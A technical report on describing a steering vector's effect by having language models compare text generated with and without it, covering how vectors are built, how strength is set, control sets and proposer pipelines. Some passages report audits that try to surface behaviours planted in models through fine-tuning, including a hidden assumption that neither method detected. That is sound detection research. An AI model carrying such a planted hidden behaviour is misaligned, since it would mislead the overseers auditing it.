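# Describing what a steering vector does by comparing text generated with and without it

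## Steering vectors and the task of describing their effect

A steering vector is a list of numbers that someone adds to a language model's internal activations during generation to change the text it produces. The person adding it may have built it for a purpose or taken it from a large, automatically produced collection. In either case, they can't tell from the numbers alone how the text will change. One way to find out is to generate text with and without the vector, then have a second language model describe the difference between the two sets.

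### Adding a vector to the activations

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a series of layers updates in turn. The list at a given layer and position is called the activation, written *h*. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses those probabilities to choose the next token. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers.

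Steering changes *h* at a chosen layer:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *v* is the steering vector, a list of as many numbers as *h*, and α is the steering strength. The model's weights don't change. But every later layer and token now depends on the altered activation, as Im and Li (2025) point out in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, so a change at one layer can redirect a whole paragraph. Implementations differ. For example, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, add the vector at every position in both the prompt and the answer. They also scale *v* to length 1 and multiply it by a factor for the layer, so that strengths are comparable across layers.

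In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "My favorite drink is". Without steering, the model continued with a margarita and then mojitos. With a coffee-related vector at strength 2 and the same random seed, it continued "coffee. I usually drink my coffee black" and then mentioned milk, sugar and aroma.

### Where steering vectors come from

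The term "steering vector" dates from 2022 and was first used more narrowly, for a vector that makes a model produce one specific sentence. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) froze GPT-2, picked a target sentence, and adjusted a random vector by gradient descent until the model produced that sentence almost word for word. Vectors added at the middle layers recovered the targets nearly perfectly, while those added at the very bottom or top mostly failed.

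Present usage developed from another experiment in the same paper. Subramani and colleagues averaged the vectors of 100 positive Yelp reviews, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, and added multiples of the result to the vector of a single negative sentence. At strengths 0.5 and 1.0 the model still wrote "the desserts were very bland", but at 1.5 it wrote "the desserts were very tasty". *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026), a retrospective, traces the idea back to 2019 experiments on older recurrent networks and notes that people now commonly use such vectors to steer towards a concept or attribute rather than an exact sentence. The rest of this report uses "steering vector" in that current sense.

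Most people now skip the sentence-by-sentence optimisation and take differences of means directly from activations. They collect texts that show a behaviour and texts that show its opposite, run both through the model, and subtract:

*v* = average of *h* over the positive texts − average of *h* over the negative texts

Im and Li prove that, for paired examples, this choice minimises the average squared distance between a shifted negative activation and its positive partner. The collection can be a single pair, as in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), where one vector is the activation for the word "Love" minus the activation for "Hate". Given the prompt "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with "you are a liar", and the steered model with "you are the best person in my life".

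Sparse autoencoders supply vectors without anyone specifying what each one should represent. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a weighted sum of directions, under a penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from the AI company Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million directions, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token. Each direction is called a feature, and any feature can serve as *v*. There are too many features for people to label by hand, so a language model usually reads passages on which a feature is active and describes what they have in common.

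### Why origin and label leave the effect open

How a vector was obtained is often good evidence of its effect. When Anthropic's researchers increased the activation of a feature that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, the model talked about the bridge. Ronge and colleagues found features for sadness, lists and hypothetical statements whose steering effects matched their labels. But a vector's effect differs from what its origin suggests often enough that one has to check.

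For difference-of-means vectors, Ong and colleagues give the broadest measurements. They built vectors for 67 behaviours, such as concision and refusal, on three open models, and had a language model score the steered outputs for all 67. In the three models, 52, 52 and 47 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. The experiment used a single layer per model, so some of the others might have worked at a different layer. Each vector that worked also shifted roughly 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, against about 0.007 points for random directions, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain it. The effects between two behaviours also need not be symmetric. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made the output disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty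 made it less thorough.

Even a steering vector's intended effect can be erratic from text to text. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven types of prompt for building vectors. All seven worked on average, but the effect on individual samples was often the opposite of the one intended. Vectors built from different prompt types also often pointed in different directions, so a behaviour does not have a single steering vector.

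The label of a sparse autoencoder feature may not describe what steering with that feature does. The label summarises text the model was processing when the feature was active, and nothing in the autoencoder's training forces the feature to have a matching effect on the text the model generates. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports that increasing the strength of a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the model's score on a test of gender bias by 10% and its score for age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views shifted answers about immigration by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for the feature specifically about immigration.

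*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which track patterns in the model's input, from output features, which make particular tokens more likely in its output. In random samples of 100 features per layer from two of Google's Gemma 2 models, input features clustered in the early layers and output features in the late ones, and few features scored high on both counts. Steering with a feature that was active on the word "primary" had no useful effect at moderate strength. At high strength, it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering with a feature associated with hair, by contrast, produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

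A feature's label can mislead about what steering with it will do. Ronge and colleagues found a late-layer feature labelled "references to coffee" that tracks the letters "coff". When they steered strongly against it, the model finished a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket" and avoided "coffin". In another case, steering with a tennis feature at strength 1 changed the sport the model named as its favourite from baseball to soccer. Tennis appeared only at strength 2, which is one reason the choice of strength matters. Ronge and colleagues were looking for counterexamples, so their cases don't show how often labels mislead.

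This is why people want a description that starts from the output. Such a description can name a vector whose effect is unknown or whose label nobody has reason to trust. It can also find side effects. According to *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026), people usually discover these only by steering across many inputs and measuring what changed, which requires a list of things to measure. Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 texts per model to fill in their table of 67 behaviours, and they would have missed a change in any behaviour outside the table. A description that someone writes after reading the texts needs no such list. It can also help with effects that a person can demonstrate but not define. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes a related technique that trains the model's internal representation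 of an invented word on responses that show a concept, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so the word gets its meaning from examples. Someone could likewise build a steering vector from drafts they liked and drafts they disliked without being able to say what separated them. A description of the steered text might then say what the difference was, or show that the vector mostly makes the text longer.

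### Stating the task

Let *D*₀ be a set of unsteered texts and *D*₁ a set of steered texts, generated by the same model from the same prompts. The task is to find a statement in ordinary language that is true of texts in *D*₁ more often than of texts in *D*₀. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) posed this problem for any two collections of text in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, and built a system in which a language model proposes the statements. Each statement must be checkable on a single text. "Mentions coffee" meets this requirement, but "the texts are more alike" does not, because it describes the whole set.

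A convenient score comes from a follow-up by Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*. Write *T*(*s*, *x*) for the certainty, between 0 and 1, that statement *s* is true of text *x*. For the statement "mentions about family", *T* is close to 1 on "My daughter loves me" and close to 0 on "I'm going to school". The score, in the notation of steering, is

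*V*(*s*) = average of *T*(*s*, *x*) over *D*₁ − average of *T*(*s*, *x*) over *D*₀

In the 2023 paper, the certainties came from three crowdworkers per text, and the automatic version used a language model instead. If the answers are yes or no, *V* is the difference between the rates of "yes" in the two sets. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the statement fits both sets equally well.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model completes "My favorite drink is" ten times with a coffee vector and ten times without.

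| Description | True of steered texts | True of unsteered texts | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| mentions coffee | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.6 |
| mentions milk or sugar | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.3 |
| uses the first person | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| mentions alcohol | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 | −0.5 |

"Mentions coffee" scores highest. Mentions of milk or sugar are probably a by-product of mentioning coffee, and with so few texts a gap of three could easily be luck. For yes-or-no answers, *V* carries the same information as AUC, the chance that a random steered text outscores a random unsteered one, with ties counting half. AUC equals (1 + *V*)/2, which is 0.8 for coffee. A description can have a high *V* without being useful. Zhong and colleagues give the example of someone who compares high-scoring with low-scoring essays to learn about style. The description "achieves higher scores" separates the two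 sets perfectly but teaches that person nothing about style.

### Why the unsteered texts are necessary

The third row of the table shows why *D*₀ is needed. The prompt invites the first person with or without the vector. Nine in ten steered texts use it, more than mention coffee, so a reader who saw only the steered texts might well list it first when describing the vector's effect. Without *D*₀, the reader would attribute to the vector anything that the model does habitually or that the prompts call for.

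Real prompts can be worse than this, because they can elicit what the vector promotes even without steering. Ronge and colleagues also gave Llama half a sentence about a part of a Swedish breakfast that grows mainly in Brazil. The unsteered model completed it with "100% Arabica coffee". A coffee vector could hardly have added much there, but someone who read only the steered text would have thought the vector had worked.

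Holding the model and the prompts constant also lets an experimenter test for causes, which most comparisons of texts do not allow. Zhong and colleagues caution that their system finds correlations rather than causes, since patients who took one drug may differ in other ways from patients who took another. In a steering experiment, the experimenter decides which texts are generated with the vector, so a difference between the sets comes either from the vector or from chance in the sampling. When several properties rise together, such as coffee and milk, it can still be unclear which one the vector should be named after.

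Finally, a vector may remove something from the text, which is hard to notice without a comparison. When Ronge and colleagues applied the coffee feature to the breakfast prompt at strength −2, the model wrote about a "100% natural" product full of vitamins and protein. A reader who saw only this text would be unlikely to guess that the steering had removed coffee. The negative score for alcohol in the table shows the same kind of loss. To catch such cases, Zhong and colleagues repeat their whole search with the two sets swapped, looking for statements that are truer of the other set.

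## Generating the steered and unsteered samples

Comparing steered with unsteered text requires choosing what to ask the model, where and how strongly to add the vector, and how to sample the answers. Two published set-ups differ on almost all of these choices. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) studies what a model learned from narrow finetuning. Its steering vector is the average difference between the model's activations after finetuning and before it, and it compares steered and unsteered text from the finetuned model. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2025) studies sparse autoencoder features and uses the texts only to score descriptions of them.

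| Choice | Minder and colleagues | Paulo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 20 chat requests unrelated to the extra training | 30 passages of web text per feature, each ending where the feature first becomes active |
| Token positions | all | the last token of the prompt and every later one |
| Strength | the largest that keeps the text coherent | a fixed average change in next-token probabilities |
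| Temperature | 1.1 | 1 |
| Text length | first 200 characters | at most 8 tokens |
| Texts per prompt | 5 | 1 steered and 1 unsteered |

### Prompts

Open-ended prompts are the natural choice for a vector whose effect is unknown, because almost any topic could come up in a plausible answer. A question with one correct answer may not reveal the effect. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, give the example of a double integral, where a sensible answer would not mention unicorns even if the vector promotes them. They instead wrote 210 open-ended prompts on travel, nature, poetry, science and similar subjects, such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished". Such prompts can still miss an effect that appears only in a particular situation.

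Someone who already suspects an effect can choose prompts to test for it. They need prompts that rarely elicit the behavior without steering to see whether a vector adds it, and prompts that often elicit it to see whether a vector removes it. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) describes both tests for an analogy vector in Google's Gemma 2 9B. Adding the vector on creative-writing prompts that don't invite analogies made the model use more of them. Subtracting it on prompts that do invite analogies lowered the analogy score from 3.22 to 2.41.

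Prompts aimed at a suspected effect are better at detecting it, but they reveal little about anything else the vector does. They can also bias the proposer, which may well mention food after reading forty answers to questions about food, whatever the vector does. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could reveal planted behaviours, such as bringing up submarines in military contexts. To avoid this bias, they removed every steering prompt that touched on the behaviour or the situation that triggers it, then gave the steered and unsteered answers to a language model that had not been told what to look for.

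Paulo and colleagues used web passages that each stop at the first token on which the feature is active, so the vector acts where the model would have used the feature anyway. This suits a feature whose effect only makes sense in certain contexts. But it requires knowing when the feature is active, and the steered and unsteered texts may differ less because the feature already affects the unsteered text.

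The steered and unsteered texts should come from the same prompts. If the unsteered texts came from a list with fewer questions about cooking, "mentions food" would separate the two sets even if the vector had nothing to do with food. Shared prompts also allow a comparison prompt by prompt, which is useful because Braun and colleagues found that the same vector often pushes individual samples in opposite directions. Averages can hide this, since a vector that makes every answer slightly more formal can have the same average effect as one that makes half of them much more formal and the rest a little less so.

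### Layer and token positions

Whoever builds the vector often sets the layer too, because a difference of means or a sparse autoencoder feature belongs to the layer whose activations it came from. The usual default is the middle of the network. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that Contrastive Activation Addition, a widely used difference-of-means method, typically works best there. Minder and colleagues tried layers at 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the depth of two small models. The middle layer gave the best steering, and results got worse at deeper layers.

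Szablewski and colleagues tried three layers and reported the best result. They could identify the best one because they knew the planted behaviour and could score each attempt against it. An unknown vector has no known behaviour to score against, so anyone with versions of it for several layers would need to describe each version separately.

Adding the vector at every position, as Minder and colleagues did, changes how the model processes the question as well as how it answers. Adding it only after the prompt doesn't change how the model processes the question, so the difference is easier to attribute to the writing. The activation at the last token of the prompt determines the first token of the answer, so starting to steer one position later leaves that first token unsteered, which matters if the whole text is eight tokens long.

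### Too little and too much strength

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) used a simplified model to derive how token probabilities change as the strength of a difference-of-means vector grows, then checked the predictions on eleven real models. The probability of most tokens rises, peaks and falls, while a few tokens keep gaining. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than related ones. So there is a useful range of strengths in which related words have become likely but the model still has many words to choose from.

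Below that range, steering already shifts the probabilities, but the favoured words are still too rare to appear in many samples, so the steered and unsteered sets look alike. Steering also does little damage at these strengths. For strengths near zero, the increase in the model's error on ordinary text is proportional to α², so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the increase.

Above the range, the text loses its connection to the prompt. A language model rescales its final activation to a standard size before turning it into token scores. Once α*v* is much larger than everything else in the sum, the rescaled result points almost exactly along *v*, whatever the prompt was. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, when the vector is added at every position, the scores approach

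*W* · norm(*v*)

where norm is the rescaling and *W* is the matrix that converts activations into token scores. The model then draws every token from the same fixed distribution.

Bhalla and colleagues compared six ways of steering towards words such as "yoga". At a moderate strength, a difference-of-means vector produced a readable passage about practising yoga and meditation. At the highest strength they tried, it produced the start of a sentence about a beginner class and then repeated the word "initially". Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature produced repetitions of "a sequence that is a sequence that is". All six methods produced repetitive text at this strength, but only the two that construct the change from the model's output vocabulary repeated words related to yoga. A reader could accurately describe the other four outputs as repetitive, but that description would fit almost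 any vector at such a strength.

A list of the most likely next tokens can remain useful at extreme strengths that make the text unreadable, but a method that relies on reading the text needs a lower strength. In experiments by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the most likely next tokens for a joy vector at α = 200 included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". In other cases, the most likely token was a dash or a full stop, and the text degenerated.

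Fixing the size of the change relative to the activation, ‖α*v*‖ / ‖*h*‖, does not equalise the effects of different methods, although Bhalla and colleagues use this ratio to put them on one scale. In their yoga examples from Gemma 2 2B, the difference-of-means vector still gave readable text at a ratio of 0.6, whereas a direction from another method already gave looping text at 0.5. Models are more sensitive to some directions than to others, so a rule for choosing the strength has to take the output into account.

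### The coherence rule

Minder and colleagues use the largest strength at which the text stays coherent. They first scale the vector to the average length of the model's activations at that layer, so that a strength of 1 means a change as large as a typical activation. Then they run a binary search between 0 and 100. At each step the model writes ten answers to a general prompt, such as a request for a story, and a small language model marks each answer as coherent or not. The search moves to higher strengths if at least eight answers pass and to lower strengths otherwise. After ten steps the remaining interval is about 0.1 wide. They then run a shorter search on each of two more prompts and average the three results, generating 200 short texts per vector in total.

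The chosen strength is approximate. With only ten answers per step, a strength at which 70% of answers are coherent still passes about 38% of the time. Averaging over three prompts can also give a strength that is too high for one of them. The choice of grading model seems to matter less. When Minder and colleagues replaced OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the chosen strengths were slightly lower but correlated at 0.93 with the originals. Bhalla and colleagues compared coherence scores from a Llama model with blind human ratings of 100 outputs from each of four models, and found correlations between 0.71 and 0.94.

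As a refinement, Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the steering strength at which the text degenerates, then searching below it for the strength that brings out the target concept most while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit. This works well for a vector with a known purpose, but with an unknown vector there is no target concept to maximise, so only the first step is possible.

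### The KL rule

The alternative is to give every vector the same measured effect on the model's predictions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*t*) log (*P*(*t*) / *Q*(*t*))

The sum runs over all tokens *t* in the vocabulary. KL divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as *Q* assigns less probability to tokens that are likely under *P*. Suppose the unsteered model gives "tea" and "coffee" a probability of 0.5 each, and steering changes these to 0.1 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. Swapping *P* and *Q* gives 0.37, so anyone reporting a KL value has to state the direction.

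Paulo and colleagues take *P* from the unsteered model and *Q* from the steered one, and define the strength of an intervention as the average over prompts *x*:

σ = average over *x* of KL(*P*(· | *x*) ‖ *P*steered(· | *x*))

They adjust α by binary search until σ is within 10% of a chosen value. The search occasionally misses that range because the divergence does not always rise steadily with α. The search needs only the model's next-token probabilities, not generated text or a grading model.

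They fix σ because a strong enough intervention is trivial to describe. If a vector makes the model write the same word every time, any reader can name its effect, and the vector will look more interpretable than one applied gently. At equal σ, the amount of change is the same, so a vector scores higher only if its change is easier to describe. The KL rule therefore suits comparisons between vectors, or between methods of finding them.

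The KL rule doesn't guarantee readable text, though. One vector may reach the KL limit by changing the topic and another by misplacing punctuation, and an average over prompts can hide a few on which the output has collapsed. The coherence rule holds legibility roughly constant and applies each vector as strongly as that allows. This gives the best chance of revealing what a single unknown vector does, so the coherence rule is the better starting point for naming one. But two vectors at their coherence limits may have changed the model's predictions by very different amounts, so a clearer description of one may only mean that it could be applied more strongly before the text broke down. The KL rule is therefore better for ranking many vectors fairly, with a check that the text is still readable.

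### Temperature, length and texts per prompt

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. The model divides its token scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. At 1 it samples from its own distribution, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely token. Very low temperatures distort the comparison, because raising a token's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 can change the whole text, while raising it from 0.05 to 0.40 may change nothing. High temperatures add variety but also errors unrelated to the vector. A temperature of 1 is the simplest choice, since the samples then reflect the same probabilities as the KL measurement. The steered and unsteered samples must use the same temperature.

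A steering vector's effect has more chances to appear in a longer text. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) expresses the KL divergence for a whole text as the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over texts that the steered model writes. (This is the divergence from steered to unsteered, the reverse of the direction above.) The total is the average evidence, on a logarithmic scale, that a text would give an ideal reader who was trying to tell whether it was steered. If each token contributed 0.1, eight tokens would add up to 0.8 and a hundred to 10. Later tokens often contribute less, because once a text mentions coffee, for example, the unsteered model would probably continue writing about coffee too.

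Short texts take less compute to generate, and a proposer can read more of them at once. But eight tokens are too few to show how an answer is organised or how it ends. Steering can also change the length of the answers. The analogy vector in *From Geometry to Behavior* increased the average answer from 49 to 57 tokens. Cutting all texts to the same length would hide that change, but if they are left uncut, the longer texts are more likely to contain any given feature. It makes sense to record the full lengths first and then compare texts cut to equal length.

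For a fixed number of texts, more prompts are usually better than more texts per prompt. Suppose the true effect varies between prompts with variance τ², and sampling adds variance σ₀² to each text's score. With *m* prompts and *k* steered and *k* unsteered texts for each, the estimated average effect has variance

(τ² + 2σ₀²/*k*) / *m*

Raising *k* reduces only the second term, while raising *m* reduces both. But repeated samples help show on which prompts the effect reverses. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used 12 prompts with 32 texts each to get a smooth curve of effect against strength.

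### Control sets

A difference between steered and unsteered text might be due to chance, to general damage from steering, or to the vector's particular direction. Extra sets of samples help separate these explanations. The simplest is a second unsteered set from the same prompts. Any difference described between the two unsteered sets reflects chance or an error by the models doing the comparison.

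Samples at several strengths show whether the described property grows with α before the text breaks down. They can also show that a vector's effect changes with strength, as with the tennis feature that promoted soccer at the lower strength.

Generating text with the negated vector, −*v*, is another way to check the description. If *v* adds analogies and −*v* removes them, as in *From Geometry to Behavior*, the description is more credible than if only one direction had been tested. A failure is harder to interpret, because the prompts may not have elicited the property in the first place. −*v* also does not necessarily promote an opposite concept. For example, if *v* is the average of joyful texts minus the average of miscellaneous ones, nothing in −*v* specifically represents sadness.

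Random vectors test for general damage. In a typical procedure, *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) draws three random directions, applies each at the same layer, positions and strength as the real vector, and averages the results. The evidence on what random vectors do is mixed, but in *From Geometry to Behavior*, random vectors of equal length left the overall score at about 3.22 for strengths up to 2, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94 at strength 1. Ong and colleagues also found that random directions had almost no effect on the behaviours they scored.

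*Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which steered models between Chinese and English, reports that random vectors of the same length as the steering vectors made some larger Qwen models drift noticeably towards English, though the steering vectors worked better in every comparison. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) used a method that adapts the steering strength to the context, and found that steering along random directions usually reduced average accuracy over eleven tasks by 8 to 20 points. A drop in quality is therefore weak evidence that a direction is meaningful. The figures don't show what a random vector does at an ordinary fixed strength, because the method tuned the strength towards a target task.

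The most direct way to use a random vector is to run its samples through the whole description procedure. If the proposer also writes "switches to English" or "is less coherent" for random vectors, the same description of the real vector is little evidence of what its particular direction does. Matching the vectors by length makes this test lenient, because a random vector often changes the model's predictions less than a real one of the same length. Matching them by how much they change the predictions, measured by KL divergence, is stricter. When Paulo and colleagues did this with features from a randomly initialised autoencoder, the effects remained hard to describe even in late layers, so the amount of change alone could not explain why the real features were easier to describe.

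## Having a language model propose the differences

A language model can read the steered and unsteered samples and describe how they differ, but a description that fits the forty texts it has read may not fit the next thousand. The usual solution is to have a proposer read a small part of each set and write candidate descriptions, then have a judge check each candidate against many more texts. Nearly all the evidence on proposers comes from comparing datasets or whole models, rather than steered and unsteered runs of one model.

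### From GPT-3 to VibeCheck

This design goes back to a 2022 system by Zhong and colleagues, which used OpenAI's GPT-3 as the proposer. Each prompt contained five texts from each set and an unfinished sentence for the model to complete: "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens left little room for more texts. When two sets overlap, ten random texts can easily fail to show the difference, so the researchers trained a small classifier to tell the sets apart and filled some of the prompts with the texts it classified most confidently. Repeating this with different texts gave 60 candidates. For each candidate, a second model, the verifier, answered a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" about 400 random pairs of texts. The system ranked the candidates by these answers and returned the top five.

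GPT-3 was poor at this task without extra training. To create training data, Zhong and colleagues compiled 302 descriptions, had GPT-3 write texts to fit each one, and paid crowdworkers to remove the texts that didn't fit. They tested the trained system on 54 pairs of text collections, each with a human description of the difference. They counted a pair as a success if at least one of the system's five descriptions had the same meaning as the human one, or close to it.

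| Proposer | Fine-tuned | Verifier re-ranks candidates | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | no | no | 4 of 54 (7%) |
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | no | yes | 17 of 54 (31%) |
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | yes | yes | 33 of 54 (61%) |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | yes | yes | 41 of 54 (76%) |

These percentages are out of date, since later systems use much stronger models and don't fine-tune the proposer. The benefit of re-ranking is a more lasting result. Re-ranking raised the successes from 4 to 17 without any change to the proposer, so in many of the failures without it, GPT-3 had written a good description but the system couldn't pick it out. Zhong and colleagues didn't measure how much the verifier still helped after fine-tuning, but they noticed that the fine-tuned proposer sometimes wrote something unrelated or described a single text at length.

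The human descriptions weren't always right either. One popular dataset supposedly separates subjective from objective sentences. The system described the objective ones as plot summaries of films and the subjective ones as quotes from film reviews, and the sentences did come from those sources. Someone who computed a steering vector from this dataset by taking the difference of means would believe it represented subjectivity, when it might represent film reviews.

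In their 2023 version, Zhong and colleagues used newer OpenAI models as proposers and gave them up to 25 texts from each set. They also added a goal, which is a few sentences on where the two sets came from and what the user wants to learn about them.

The same year, *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied the design to images with a system called VisDiff. The paper compared several proposers, each working from 20 images per set. The best one read captions of the images. Another used embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents images. It subtracted the average embedding of one set from that of the other and had a language model put the result into words. On 50 pairs of sets with subtle differences, such as people doing yoga in the mountains and people meditating there, the top description from the caption-based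 proposer received 61% of the possible credit, and the best of its top five received 80%. Subtracting embeddings received 12% and 23%. Subtracting embeddings did far better, at 68% and 85%, on pairs where one set mostly had an attribute that the other lacked, such as being a cartoon.

A similar shortcut for steering is to average the embeddings of the steered texts and of the unsteered texts separately, then translate the difference between the averages into words. Going by VisDiff, this might work for a vector that adds something new to the text, but probably not for one that replaces something with a similar thing.

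Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, returned to text, comparing chat models' answers to the same prompts. The proposer, GPT-4o, reads five prompts at a time with both answers and writes each difference as an axis, for example from formal to friendly. The system merges similar axes, keeps about ten, and has other language models score the answers on them. It trains a simple classifier to predict from the scores which model wrote each answer, then shows GPT-4o the pairs that the classifier gets wrong and asks what differences are missing. In a comparison of Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, three rounds of this raised the classifier's accuracy from 69% to 80%.

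The extra rounds seem useful when a vector has an obvious effect that makes a second one hard to notice. Once "mentions coffee" is on the list, the best place to look for other differences is in the pairs where both texts mention coffee or neither does.

VibeCheck's results also show some of what a proposer overlooks. In an earlier study, 200 people read answers by humans and by ChatGPT and identified ten characteristic differences. VibeCheck found most of them but missed that ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts and that it sticks strictly to the question. Dunlap and colleagues attribute these omissions to GPT-4o having the same weaknesses.

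### Three ways to produce candidates

The simplest method is to show the proposer a batch of texts from each set, ask for a list of differences, then repeat with other batches and pool the answers. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) does this separately for each group of related prompts, showing the proposer about 20 pairs of answers from the group and asking for a single statement. Applied to a steering vector, this would give one description per subject area, which could reveal an effect that appears only in answers to, say, medical questions. The drawback of batches is that the proposer has to notice a pattern across many texts at once, and there is no record of how many of them it relied on.

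The alternative is to go pair by pair. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, turned the ideas of VibeCheck into a pipeline of this kind ("model diffing" means finding out how two models behave differently). It has five steps:

1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reads one prompt with both answers and lists the differences, noting which model shows each property more strongly.
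2. The pipeline replaces "Model A" and "Model B" with a neutral placeholder and keeps a record of which was which. This way "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" end up in the same place.
3. An embedding model turns each difference into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups the differences that lie close together.
4. Gemini summarises each cluster in one testable statement, such as "Provides short and concise answers".
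5. The pipeline assigns the statement to the model that most of the differences in the cluster point to. If that model accounts for less than 65% of them, it discards the cluster.

The last step is especially important for steering. Even without steering, two texts that the same model writes from the same prompt differ by chance in length, examples and tone, and Gemini will list those differences too. About half of them should point to the steered text, so the 65% rule removes most large clusters that contain only chance differences. It is much less reliable for small clusters. If each difference is equally likely to point either way, a cluster of 20 passes about 26% of the time, and a cluster of 100 passes less than 1% of the time. A statement from a small cluster is therefore weak evidence until a judge has checked it on other texts.

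The third approach uses a sparse autoencoder to find the differences and a language model to describe them. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) run every text through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record which of the autoencoder's 65,536 features are active anywhere in the text. For each feature, they compute the share of texts in each set where it is active and subtract one share from the other. A language model then writes new labels for the 200 features with the largest differences, based on examples of text where each one is active, and condenses these labels into at most ten statements.

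Unlike the features used as steering vectors, these features only tag finished text, so they can come from a different model than the one that generated it. Their labels are also more trustworthy for tagging than for steering, because tagging depends only on where a feature is active, not on what steering with it does.

Jiang and colleagues gave the reader only the answers. Kempf and colleagues point out that "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?". Their version also gives the reader the prompt, but counts only features that are active on the answer. The same change makes sense for steered text, particularly if the answers are short.

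### Pairs against features

Jiang and colleagues compared their method with two pipelines that used only language models. The differences they found using features were larger on average, and the language-model pipelines cost two to eight times as much. Their method saves the most when there are many comparisons, because the tags for a set of texts can be reused. Someone describing a thousand vectors could tag the unsteered texts once, then tag only the steered texts for each vector.

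Kempf and colleagues then ran their pair-by-pair pipeline against an adapted version of the feature method. Both pipelines proposed statements from answers to the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and a judge tested the statements on 500 other prompts. To make the output comparable, the researchers asked the feature method for 40 statements instead of ten and had a language model even out the phrasing. They made three comparisons, all between whole models and none involving a steering vector:

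- Qwen 2.5 7B before and after fine-tuning on risky financial advice
- Gemma 2 9B before and after fine-tuning to assume that the user is a woman
- two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

The two methods were about equally accurate. Accuracy here means how often the judge picks the predicted model when a statement applies. For Qwen and Gemma, both methods averaged above 87%. For the Gemini releases, the feature method averaged 72% and the pair-by-pair method 63%. Neither method described the assumption planted in Gemma, which rarely appeared in the sampled answers.

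This result is less favourable to features than the earlier one, probably in part because Kempf and colleagues built a better language-model pipeline to compare against. They also used separate scores for how often a statement applies and how reliably it points to the right model, whereas Jiang and colleagues combined the two in one number.

The methods didn't always find the same differences. Only the pair-by-pair pipeline found that the fine-tuned Qwen model wrote much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens against 496 for the original. It also found that the fine-tuned model made up facts, which suggests that newer proposers can detect at least some of what VibeCheck missed. The feature method found a preference for aggressive growth strategies in business and, for Gemini, greater use of mathematical notation. If the budget allows, running both methods and pooling the candidates makes sense.

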